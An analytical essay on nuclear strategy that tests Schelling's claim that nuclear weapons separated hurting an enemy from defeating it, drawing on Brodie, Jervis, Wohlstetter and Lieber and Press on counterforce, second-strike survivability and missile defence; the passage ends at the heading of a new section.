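Schelling's claim holds in a modified form. Before 1945, a country at war with a rival of about equal strength had to win a contest of force before it could hurt the rival's people enough to make it surrender. That contest could be at sea or in the air rather than against the army. Sparta won at sea in 405 BC, and Britain had done so by 1915 without a great battle. The Allies won in the air in the spring of 1944, and the air war against Japan likewise depended on capturing islands within range. Schelling's phrase "military victory" is too narrow for these cases, because each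 attacker controlled the sea or the air while the enemy's army was still fighting.

Even then, the harm worked slowly. Germany surrendered in 1918 after four years of blockade and in 1945 after nearly five years of bombing, and both times its army was also collapsing. A slow attack gives the victim time to disperse its factories, find other food, or win the war on land. To make the difference that Schelling describes, a new weapon would have to reach its targets without a military victory first, as the V-2 did, and inflict its full damage before the other side could adapt.

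## What nuclear weapons changed

The figures make Schelling's remark about exterminating the Japanese without atomic bombs plausible. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands, less than an eighth of what fell on Germany. The Survey put civilian deaths at about 330,000, including those from the atomic bombs. The first big fire raid on Tokyo, on 9 March 1945, killed or injured about 185,000 people in one night. Bombing alone would have destroyed Japan's cities long before it killed all of its people, but Japan also depended on shipping for much of its food, and the B-29s that burned its cities were also laying mines in its waters, as the air force history *Hitting Home* describes.

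In Schelling's view, the Americans had no reason to go on killing for months after the fury of the war had passed, and would have lacked the persistence to do so. Nuclear weapons therefore changed how much harm a single weapon did, how fast the harm came, how few people had to agree to it, and whether it had to wait for victory, but not how many people a country could kill.

### More harm from each weapon

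Germany's V-2 rocket could reach an undefeated enemy but did too little damage. The Germans fired more than 3,000 of them in combat, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket*, each with a warhead of about a tonne. Together the warheads carried about 3 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). *Nuclear Deterrence* gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as about 15 kilotons. One aircraft therefore delivered about five times as much energy in a morning as the V-2 campaign did in nearly seven months.

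The rocket total is slightly high, because not every V-2 arrived. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* counts 1,115 that hit England and 1,524 that fell on the Continent, which lowers it to about 2.6 kilotons.

A more serious problem is that energy is a poor measure of damage. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy, as Brodie pointed out in 1946, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. For a bomb equal to 15,000 tons of TNT,

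15,000^(2/3) ≈ 600

and it flattens about as much ground as 600 one-ton bombs spaced evenly across a city. By that measure, 3,000 V-2s could have flattened five Hiroshimas.

The rockets fell far short of this because nobody could space them evenly. They scattered over many miles and killed about two and a half people for each one that hit England. At that rate, it would have taken some 57,000 rockets to kill the 140,000 people usually counted as victims of the Hiroshima bomb. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946) put the deaths at only 70,000 to 80,000, which would still have taken about 30,000 rockets. The bomb also killed by fire and radiation, and it caught people in the open on their way to work.

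Some American air force officers tried to play down the bomb by saying that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but replied that the 500 or more bombers needed could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time if they carried atomic bombs. The Survey's estimate was lower, at about 210 B-29s, but by either figure one aircraft could now do damage that had previously required hundreds.

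### What a defence had to stop

Before 1945, Brodie explains, strategic bombing did its damage cumulatively, so an air force had to return again and again. Defenders could succeed by inflicting heavier losses on each raid than the attacker could sustain, even if they never stopped a raid completely. Brodie put that limit at about 10 per cent, but warned readers not to take the figure too literally.

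Suppose that an air force has 100 bombers and no replacements, and that the defenders shoot down a tenth of those that come each time. After ten raids the attacker has

100 × 0.9^10 ≈ 35

bombers left, which may well end the campaign. If the bombers are shot down before they reach the target, the ten raids together deliver about 590 loads of bombs. On the Survey's estimate of 210 loads to a Hiroshima, that is enough to destroy fewer than three such cities. Real air forces did get replacements, so the sum exaggerates how quickly they shrank. But the American losses at Schweinfurt were well above 10 per cent, and the Americans did stop.

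Suppose the same 100 bombers each carry one atomic bomb and the defenders shoot down 90 of them, far more than any air defence of the war managed against a large bomber force. The ten that get through can destroy ten cities in a day. The attacker has lost nearly all its bombers, but it does not need a second raid. Even if each bomber had a 99 per cent chance of being shot down, the chance that at least one of the hundred got through would still be 63 per cent.

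Brodie drew on the British defence against the V-1 flying bomb. On its best day, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, and four reached London. That was a triumph against ordinary warheads, but four atomic bombs would have destroyed much of the city. He concluded that an air force that had lost the battle for the sky could still get through if it accepted heavy losses, and that atomic bombs made those losses worth accepting. An attacker no longer needed to win in the air first, as the Allies had over Germany in 1944.

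The argument holds only if the attacker has bombs to spare. In 1945 the United States had only a handful, and its commanders wanted every one delivered. General Arnold, the head of the army's air forces, still thought an atomic attack needed air superiority. Brodie replied that the bombs would become cheaper and more plentiful, which they did, though it took several years.

### Speed and control

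German factories survived years of bombing because they had time to disperse and repair, but an atomic attack leaves no time for either. Brodie expected it to kill a larger share of the people than conventional bombing for the same amount of damage to buildings. A city can get its people into shelters when a huge enemy air force is approaching, but it has far less chance of doing so when a few aircraft flying very high can carry out the attack.

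In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that a war short enough to be fought without sleep gives leaders no chance for a change of mood. He writes that the Crusaders who took Jerusalem in 1099 burned things they might have carried away if they had had time to think. He thought it imaginable that the United States might destroy 200 million Russians in a war of his own day, but not that it would have destroyed 80 million Japanese in World War II.

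Earlier wars also had what Schelling calls limitation by termination, meaning that they ended, usually by negotiation, before the winner had used its full power to hurt. If the worst can happen on the first day of a war, the two sides have to restrain themselves while they are still fighting.

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argues that a conventional war has to go on for a long time to do enormous damage, and that either side can offer terms at any stage. Governments often waste this opportunity, as they did for four years after 1914. In a nuclear war, they could not count on having time to negotiate before the enormous damage was done.

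Nuclear weapons allow this speed but don't require it. Schelling imagines a war in which each side can drop only one bomb a day, and says it would look like terrorist guerrilla warfare on a massive scale, with plenty of time to bargain. If both sides' weapons are safe from attack, neither has to hurry, but a government may feel forced to if it fears losing its weapons before it can use them.

Nuclear weapons also left the decision to kill millions of people to fewer people. Killing that many with bayonets takes many soldiers willing to keep killing, and Schelling recalls that before 1914, writers about the future feared mass armies, with millions of people caught up in national wars. By the 1960s, a few leaders and a small number of trained crews were enough. The first American plan to combine all the country's nuclear forces took effect in April 1961. Carried out in full, it would have sent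 more than 3,000 weapons against over a thousand targets, and it gave the president very little choice. Schelling seems to have had this sort of plan in mind when he worried about programs that might take a war out of human control once it had begun.

Central control had weak points, though. Brodie noted that the president, all his successors and the senior commanders were in Washington, so one bomb might leave nobody to organise resistance. Leaders also had less control than they supposed. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. According to Jervis, Kennedy remarked that there was always someone who didn't get the word.

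### Why Hiroshima is a poor example

The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what one weapon could do, and how fast. But the United States had already won much of the war against Japan, so the attacks are not an example of hurting an enemy without winning first.

The plane that bombed Hiroshima on 6 August took off from Tinian, in the Mariana Islands, which American forces had captured in the summer of 1944. Before that, B-29s had flown against Japan from China, and on their first raid from there each carried about thirty tons of fuel and only two tons of bombs. By August 1945 Japan's navy was almost gone, and its air force was saving its remaining planes and fuel to meet an invasion. The bomber reached Hiroshima with two other aircraft and met no fighters. Three days later the crew that bombed Nagasaki ran so short of fuel that they had to land on Okinawa, which American troops had taken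 in June after nearly three months of fighting. In a passage Brodie quotes, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, described Japan as "an essentially defeated enemy."

 Japan's army, however, had not collapsed. It still had several million men under arms, many of them waiting on the home islands, so the United States had not yet won a military victory. It had won control of the sea and the air, as the Allies had over Germany by the spring of 1944. Hiroshima therefore belongs with the older cases, in which an attacker reached the enemy's people over an undefeated army but only after winning somewhere else. Japan could not do anything similar in return, so the case says nothing about premise 5 either. (Historians also dispute how far the bombs brought about the surrender.)

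Brodie thought the next war would be different because an atomic bomber could fly much further. An ordinary bomber has to carry a heavy load, keep fuel for the journey home and survive to fly again. But an air force might sacrifice an aircraft and its crew to destroy a city with an atomic bomb, so the aircraft could use all its fuel on the way out. In November 1945 a B-29 flew non-stop from Guam to Washington, almost 8,200 miles. Brodie concluded that any world power could now destroy the cities of any other from its own territory. His conclusion was premature, because the crew had stripped the plane of guns and armour and no enemy was trying to stop it.

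### How decoupling came in stages

It took about twenty years for the weapons to catch up with Brodie's argument.

| Date | What appeared | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | American fission bombs, carried by B-29s | One aircraft could destroy a city, if it had a base within range |
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | The American monopoly ended, though Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights |
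| November 1952 to November 1955 | American and Soviet thermonuclear bombs | One weapon could destroy even the largest city |
| 1955–56 | B-52 and Tu-95 bombers in service | Both countries had jet or turboprop bombers with intercontinental range |
| August 1957 to 1960 | Intercontinental missiles, first tested successfully by the Soviet Union | An attack could arrive in about half an hour, and fighters and guns could not stop it |
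| November 1960 | First patrol of an American submarine with Polaris missiles | A country could hide part of its force at sea and retaliate after an attack |

The early nuclear arsenal fell well short of Schelling's claim. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan for atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a fall of 30 to 40 per cent in industrial capacity. The United States could do this harm without first defeating the Soviet army, but the committee concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war with Germany and had kept fighting.

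Thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusing hydrogen, removed most of that doubt. The largest American test, in March 1954, released 15 megatons, a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule, it could flatten about a hundred times the area. Its radioactive fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 130 kilometres away. With weapons of this size, a bomber that missed its target by several kilometres would still destroy it.

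Missiles could reach their targets without a battle in the air. The V-2 had done this on a small scale, but the new missiles could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Submarines made it much harder for an attacker to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they were used.

The two superpowers reached each stage at different times. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union could devastate Western Europe, but in October 1962 it still had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Its first submarines comparable to the Polaris boats entered service in 1967. Premises 3 and 4 were therefore true of an American attack on the Soviet Union by about the mid-1950s, and of a Soviet attack on the United States several years later. Premise 5 became secure for both only in the second half of the 1960s, around the time Schelling's book came out.

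### Destroying the country before its army

A country that can hurt its enemy without winning might also destroy it without winning. Schelling calls this a reversal of the sequence of war. In the American Civil War, the North could hope that the Southern armies would collapse well before Southern society did. Even under blockade and bombing, a government could expect to lose, or choose to surrender, before its people were annihilated. In an all-out nuclear war, the cities might be destroyed first, while much of the army was still in the field.

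Brodie uses navies as an example. Ships at sea are hard to hit and can spread out, so a fleet might survive an atomic war almost intact even if the country it was meant to defend did not. It would then have no trade to protect and no factories to supply it, and would soon be unable to operate.

This reversal also undermines the bargain that makes hurting useful. In the old sequence, the winner had a defeated people at its mercy and could offer to spare them. A country that has to destroy the enemy nation to disable its forces uses up what Schelling calls the power to hurt. It has nothing left to offer, and the survivors have little reason to give in.

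He says only that nuclear weapons *threaten* to reverse the sequence. They make it possible to destroy a country before defeating it, but governments can still choose other targets or stop early, which is why he took McNamara's proposal to spare cities seriously. The reversal is therefore less certain than premise 4. A country with enough nuclear weapons can hurt an undefeated enemy whatever strategy it adopts, but it destroys the enemy before defeating it only if both sides fail to hold back.

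### When the loser can hurt the winner

Brodie thought that a country that didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation would be more tempted to attack. When two rivals can each retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, both are vulnerable however the fighting goes. Brodie wrote that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either country, it matters little that one has 6,000 and the other 2,000.

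Jervis argues that neither side could win an all-out nuclear war. Britain and France came out of the Second World War no better off than they went in, but fighting still made sense because giving in to Hitler would have left them worse off. After an all-out nuclear war, neither side would be better off than before, and each would have done better to make the concessions that would have avoided the war.

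American officials did not always see it that way. A secret 1972 White House memorandum called for enough forces to ensure that the United States would come out of a nuclear war in "discernibly better shape" than the Soviet Union. Jervis calls this thinking remarkably apolitical because it compares how badly off each side would be but leaves out whether the winner would regret having fought.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace between the great powers, because the prospect of another world war was frightening enough. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor may be more terrifying than one from the fifth, but anyone who enjoys life will avoid both. Jervis replied that the Second World War destroyed the governments that started it but not the Allies, and that most people even in the defeated countries survived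 and many later prospered. With conventional weapons, at least one side can hope to profit. Governments also look for ways to win without heavy losses, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. Mueller is probably right that modern governments need less deterring than people assume, but his comparison leaves out the possibility that the winner of a conventional war could come out of it fairly well.

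Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that nuclear weapons should make countries cautious even when they are winning. The closer an attacker comes to a large victory over a nuclear power, the more likely it is to provoke retaliation. The attacker can safely pursue only small gains, which are hardly worth a war. A country that relies on retaliation also needs less territory to be secure. The Soviet Union survived the German invasion of 1941 because it could retreat a thousand kilometres, but a small country with well-hidden missiles does not need that room.

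Waltz adds that one side's improvements in weapons matter less than they used to. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete because battleships had to fight each other. A missile aimed at a city remains useful even if the enemy builds a better one, but only as long as the enemy's missiles cannot destroy it on the ground and no defence can stop it.

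Robert Powell took up the problem this leaves. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) he asked how a country can put pressure on another when carrying out its threat would be suicidal. One answer, which he developed from Schelling, is that neither side has to threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately. Each can let a crisis become more dangerous and wait for the other to back down. If w is the value of prevailing, s the value of submitting and d the value of disaster, a country will stand firm as long as the chance of disaster is below

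(w − s) / (w − d)

Suppose that prevailing in a dispute is worth 10 to a country, submitting is worth 0 and disaster is worth −990. The country will run a risk of disaster of up to 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, rather than submit. If only its opponent can suffer a nuclear attack, and disaster is worth only −10 to the country itself, it will run a risk of up to 10/20, or 50 per cent. It can then push a crisis much further than its opponent can. When both are vulnerable, both have to be careful, and the one that cares more about the dispute has the advantage.

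The formula is too simple because it leaves out military strength. Powell argued in a 2015 article that a country can improve its chances in a limited war by using more force, but that this also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. Conventional forces still matter in his account, but how much of them a country is willing to use depends on the risk it will accept.

### The theory of the nuclear revolution

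Jervis later developed these ideas into a theory of how nuclear weapons change international politics, usually called the theory of the nuclear revolution. In a summary quoted in the blog essay *Variable MADness*, he expects peace between the superpowers, few crises, and neither side to be very eager to press an advantage to the limit. He also expects the status quo to be fairly easy to preserve, and political outcomes not to be closely related to which side has the stronger nuclear or conventional forces.

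This theory goes further than Schelling's claim about hurting and winning. Schelling's claim requires only that one country have weapons that can reach the other's people without first defeating its army. The theory requires mutual second-strike capability, meaning that each side would have enough nuclear forces left after an attack to do unacceptable harm in return. For several years, only the United States met Schelling's requirement.

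The Cold War fits the theory reasonably well. Jervis, writing in 1988, found no severe crisis between the superpowers for over a quarter of a century, unless one strained to count 1973. Conflicts involving other countries fit less well. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. In 1973 Syria, which had none, nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights, and the Israelis had no reason to be sure that it would stop there. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The theory can explain why all of these wars stayed limited, but nuclear weapons did not prevent them.

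Waltz and Jervis disagreed about how far the pattern would extend to new nuclear states. Waltz expected them to behave much as the old ones had, because the weapons would make them cautious too. Jervis thought the superpowers had kept the peace partly because neither badly wanted to change the status quo. A government that finds its situation intolerable may take risks that look mad to outsiders, and persuade itself that it can control them.

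## Whether a disarming strike or missile defence makes victory matter again

Schelling's claim that winning a war no longer protects the winner holds only while the loser can still hit the winner with nuclear weapons. If a country destroys or intercepts those weapons, the old sequence returns even if the loser's army is untouched, and one side can again win first and then hurt the other safely.

Schelling had already used his two gunfighters in *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued as Schelling (1980). He explains that each man had a reason to draw first, and that knowing the other had one too gave him a second reason. The survivor could say that he had killed in self-defence a man who was about to kill him in self-defence. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

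A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons, especially nuclear ones, to limit what the enemy can do in return. It can disarm the enemy only if it destroys the enemy's second-strike capability. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 that each had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack.

### Striking second

Schelling took much of this from Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the American air force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the common belief that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere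 assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weapon that is good at one of these is often bad at another. For instance, a submarine is hard to find but hard to send orders to.

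Most of the hurdles fit into a simple formula for the number of warheads delivered in retaliation:

D = N × s × w × p

Here N is the number of warheads before the attack, s the share that survives it, w the share of survivors that launches and works, and p the share of those that gets past the defences. Take a country with 200 warheads. If 10 per cent survive, 80 per cent of those work and 50 per cent get through, then

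D = 200 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 8

The attacker has destroyed 180 of the 200 warheads and shot down half of those that flew, but may still lose eight cities. To reduce the expected number of warheads that arrive to one, it has to destroy 98.75 per cent of them before launch (s = 1.25 per cent). Even then, if each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one arrives is 63 per cent. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent requires destroying about 99.87 per cent before launch.

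The formula does not give the number of warheads needed to deter an attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered extremely well from its losses in the Second World War, and he thought its leaders might sometimes be confident of losing far fewer people in a nuclear war. If the alternative was a disastrous defeat elsewhere, striking first could look like the smaller risk. But McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any leader would recognise in advance that bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities was a catastrophic blunder. The prospect of eight warheads in return would deter a leader who thinks this way, but it might not deter one who thinks as Wohlstetter feared.

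Schelling also worked out how the size of a force affects its safety. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and that the defender needs 100 left to retaliate. If the defender starts with 200, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles to leave it with too few. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Disarmament could therefore make a surprise attack easier. This calculation assumes that each weapon is a separate target, which was far from true of bombers in the 1950s. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile costing 16 million dollars could eliminate an unprotected squadron costing half a billion. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

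### The case that arsenals are vulnerable

Both superpowers spent heavily on clearing Wohlstetter's hurdles. By the late 1960s they had missiles in concrete silos and in submarines, and most analysts came to think a disarming strike was impossible because nobody could find the submarines. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, show that this was too optimistic. The United States had laid a network of underwater microphones that could pick up Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. The microphones gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send an American submarine to follow the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

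American intelligence had done similarly well against targets on land. The government had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and had a good idea where Soviet air bases were, although RAND analysts assumed in the 1950s that the United States could not find them. In 1960 Soviet crews still needed six to eight hours just to load their bombers. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked on any particular date, since a successful strike requires more than finding the weapons.

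In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2006) used a computer model to simulate a surprise American nuclear attack on Russia. They aimed the most accurate warheads at the hardest targets, and the fastest at the forces that could react most quickly. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

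A successful strike depended heavily on surprise. In 2006 all nine Russian missile submarines were in port most of the time, the mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, and Russia's radars had a gap facing the Pacific. Lieber and Press accepted that an attack on a Russian force already on alert would probably fail. This is a serious limitation, because a president is most likely to consider such an attack in a crisis, when Russian forces would already be on alert. The longer article behind the essay, *The End of MAD?* (2006), claims more cautiously that the United States could "conceivably" disarm Russia or China.

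In *Nuclear Exchange*, a set of replies by Flory, Payne and colleagues (2006), the Defense Department complained that the essay contained so many errors that the department had to correct the record, though it would have been very unlikely to admit to seeking the ability to disarm Russia. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, replied in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that primacy had been a poorly defined and elusive goal throughout the Cold War.

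The second version of the argument relies less on the state of one country's forces. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) estimate that the chance of one American warhead destroying a hardened silo rose between 1985 and 2017 from 54 to 74 per cent for a land-based missile, and from 9 to 80 per cent for a submarine's missile. Submarines that could once threaten only cities and other soft targets could therefore now attack silos. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, they put the 2017 figure for submarines at about 90 per cent, probably because they assume a more reliable missile.

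Greater accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. A warhead that explodes near the ground raises a dust cloud within about eight seconds, and for the next twenty minutes the dust can destroy any warhead that flies through it. Warheads also have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion may wreck the next one. Planners therefore used to gain little from aiming more than two warheads at a silo, because if the first one missed, its dust protected the silo from the third. Modern warheads still fail, but they hardly ever miss, and one that breaks down on the way raises no dust to block those that follow.

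Lieber and Press applied these figures to 100 shelters for mobile missiles and 200 hardened silos.

| Attack | Shelters left, of 100 | Silos left, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 land-based missile, two warheads per target | 8 | 42 |
| 2017 submarine missile, smaller warhead with a new fuse, two per target | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 submarine missile, larger warhead, two per target, with replacements for missiles that fail at launch | 0 | 0 |
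| 2017 submarine missile, larger warhead, three per target | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, if one warhead fails to destroy a silo 46 per cent of the time, two will both fail about 21 per cent of the time, which leaves 42 of the 200 silos intact.

In a modelled search for mobile missiles on North Korea's roads, four drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could watch 54 per cent of the road network. Four stealthy drones inside the country could get within sight of 84 per cent of the roads in five minutes, if other sensors directed them. Together, the two groups covered 97 per cent. If the United States and its allies shared their radar satellites, one would pass within view of North Korea as often as every 24 minutes.

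Accurate weapons might also let an attacker kill far fewer civilians. Lieber and Press compared two attacks on five imaginary nuclear sites in North Korea. Ten large warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula, mainly through fallout. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding high enough to create little fallout, would destroy the same sites and kill about as many people as a conventional attack might, provided the sites were outside cities. A government could then disarm its enemy without much harming the enemy's people, and could still threaten them afterwards.

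### Why an attacker might hold back

Nobody has tried a disarming nuclear strike, so every estimate of how one would go depends on test results and guesses. Lieber and Press acknowledge that their table is only the output of a model and leaves out crew skill, the quality of the intelligence and the chance that the victim launches its missiles before the warheads land.

The sums also assume that warheads fail independently. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, lists bias, unreliable missiles, fratricide (one warhead destroying another) and launch on warning among the constraints on counterforce. Bias is an error that all missiles of a type share, perhaps because nobody has tested them on the Arctic route they would fly in a war. If the first warhead misses a silo for this reason, the second and third will probably miss it too.

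Even without such problems, a strike expected to destroy every missile could leave some intact. Suppose that three warheads are aimed at each silo and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. All three will fail one time in a thousand, so across 200 silos the chance that at least one survives is about 18 per cent. A surviving missile may carry several warheads. The North Korean search has a similar weakness, since 3 per cent of the roads remain out of sight and launchers may be in tunnels.

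Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the general trend but thinks readers may get an exaggerated idea of how vulnerable mobile forces are. Because navies keep their present abilities secret, the evidence about submarines comes from the Cold War and does not show how vulnerable they are now. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the North Korean results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Ludvik adds that great powers have considered disarming small nuclear states in several crises, but none has done it.

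Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that planners who compare forces in this way are treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones. He thought that a leader cares about whether his own country might be devastated, and that no calculation could make him sure it would not be. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter reached a similar conclusion about China in 2016, arguing that the United States should not try to keep the ability to limit damage from Chinese retaliation, because China could probably defeat the attempt and because trying would pressure both countries to escalate early in a crisis. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' general position, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

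These replies work well when the alternative to attacking is peace, but less well if a leader believes the enemy is about to attack anyway. Wohlstetter insisted that deterrence was a matter of comparing risks. With the figures used earlier, an enemy that fires all 200 of its warheads first delivers 200 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 80. A leader who strikes first can expect eight to land on his country. If he cares only about that number, he should strike as soon as he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above one in ten. This calculation is crude, but it shows that a disarming strike can be tempting even when nobody expects it to work completely. Lieber and Press have this sort of case in mind when they warn about a country that threatens to use nuclear weapons during a conventional war.

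A country that fears a disarming strike can also build up its forces beforehand. In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that the United States had a first-strike capability against China, which had only 18 intercontinental missiles, and should be able to maintain it for a decade or more. Michael Krepon wrote for the Stimson Center in 2017 that they had been right about American primacy, but that Moscow and Beijing had noticed it too. Russia rebuilt its forces when it could afford to, and China began building mobile missiles and submarine missiles able to carry several warheads each. By 2025 outside estimates gave China about 600 warheads and hundreds of new silos, and the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) describes China as surging towards parity with the United States.

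Artificial intelligence could help a country search for hidden nuclear forces, since satellites, drones and underwater microphones collect far more data than people can examine. In *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expected AI to make these forces easier to track, but doubted that it would give any government enough confidence to attack. Better analysis can find a faint signal only if a sensor recorded it. The country hiding its forces can also use AI, for example to design decoys or plan when to move its launchers. AI has improved so quickly that past experience is a poor guide here. Lieber and Press warn that a country relying on concealment may not find out that its forces are no longer hidden.

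### Missile defence after a first strike

A missile defence lowers p, the share of warheads that gets through. If the defence in the earlier example let through 10 per cent of warheads instead of 50, an attacker could reduce the expected number that get through to one by destroying 93.75 per cent of the enemy's force instead of 98.75 per cent.

Critics of missile defence usually say that Russia or China could overwhelm it with warheads and decoys. Lieber and Press agreed in 2006, but argued that a modest defence would be useful against the warheads left after an American first strike. For example, suppose a defence can stop at most 15 warheads. If all 200 of the enemy's warheads survive and 160 of them work, 145 get through. If a first strike leaves only 20 and 16 of them work, one gets through. The defence therefore protects a country well only if that country strikes first.

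According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Russian officials fear a combined attack with nuclear weapons, conventional missiles and cyber operations, after which American defences would "mop up" any surviving Russian missiles. Even if the United States doesn't intend such an attack, Russian planners have to consider what its weapons could do.

Schelling distinguished between defending cities and defending weapons. An even chance of saving Chicago from a hydrogen bomb was a poor prospect, but a defence that saved a large part of the retaliatory force could make an attack pointless. Defending missiles raises s for their owner without weakening the other side's ability to retaliate, whereas defending cities can weaken it. This thinking influenced the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002.

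In January 2025 President Trump ordered a nationwide missile shield, later named Golden Dome. Earlier American policy was to defend the homeland against small attacks, especially from North Korea, and to rely on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order extended the defence to attacks by major powers. It also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, and committed the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability.

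The plan would need a very large number of interceptors, because those in low orbit keep moving round the Earth and only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that trying to stop ten North Korean missiles fired in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 for each missile. At that ratio, the shield could not stop a full Russian attack. It might do better against a few missiles that survived an American strike, although submarines could launch those from unexpected places.

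Other countries can respond to a missile shield without believing it will work. Krepon warned that defences unable to intercept a real attack were still highly likely to make rivals build more missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which avoid the path through space that interceptors are meant to cover. More warheads raise N and new routes raise p, so the retaliation may be no smaller than before.

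### Is the nuclear revolution a myth?

If the theory of the nuclear revolution is right, countries with second-strike capability have much less reason to compete for power. Lieber and Press dispute the theory in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, which includes a chapter based on the 2017 article. They accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks extremely well, but reject the idea that second-strike capability is easy to get and permanent. A country that might lose it has good reason to go on building weapons, looking for allies and worrying about its rival's wealth, as the superpowers did throughout the Cold War. Jervis and other defenders of the theory blamed the arms race on misguided leaders, military bureaucracies and domestic politics.

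The history of Soviet submarines is good evidence for Lieber and Press. The Soviet Union learned in the late 1960s that the Americans were following its boats, and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures, which included keeping later submarines in protected waters near its own coast. Russia and China also rebuilt their forces after 2006. In each case a large country needed a lot of money and time to restore its position, and the United States did not attack in the meantime. Lieber and Press therefore seem right about why countries compete, but Jervis also seems right that an advantage in weapons has not made leaders willing to use them.

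Recent writers disagree about whether such an advantage is useful short of war. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines four crises that advocates of superiority rely on, from Cuba in 1962 to Kargil in 1999, and disputes that nuclear advantage gave anyone coercive leverage. Acton and Panda, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, think nuclear weapons probably give countries political power, but not much.

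Both sides of the dispute accept that victory protects a country if it can destroy or intercept enough of the enemy's weapons. Separating punishment from victory therefore requires nuclear weapons that the enemy cannot find or destroy, crews who will receive their orders, and missiles that can get past the defences. A country with a few bombs at a known airfield can hurt an undefeated enemy only by firing first, and the enemy has a strong reason to destroy those bombs before it can. The United States and Russia can count on hurting an enemy that has attacked them, and China probably can too. North Korea has enough warheads to destroy several cities, but it can't be sure that any would survive an American strike.

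## Whether pain without victory brings concessions

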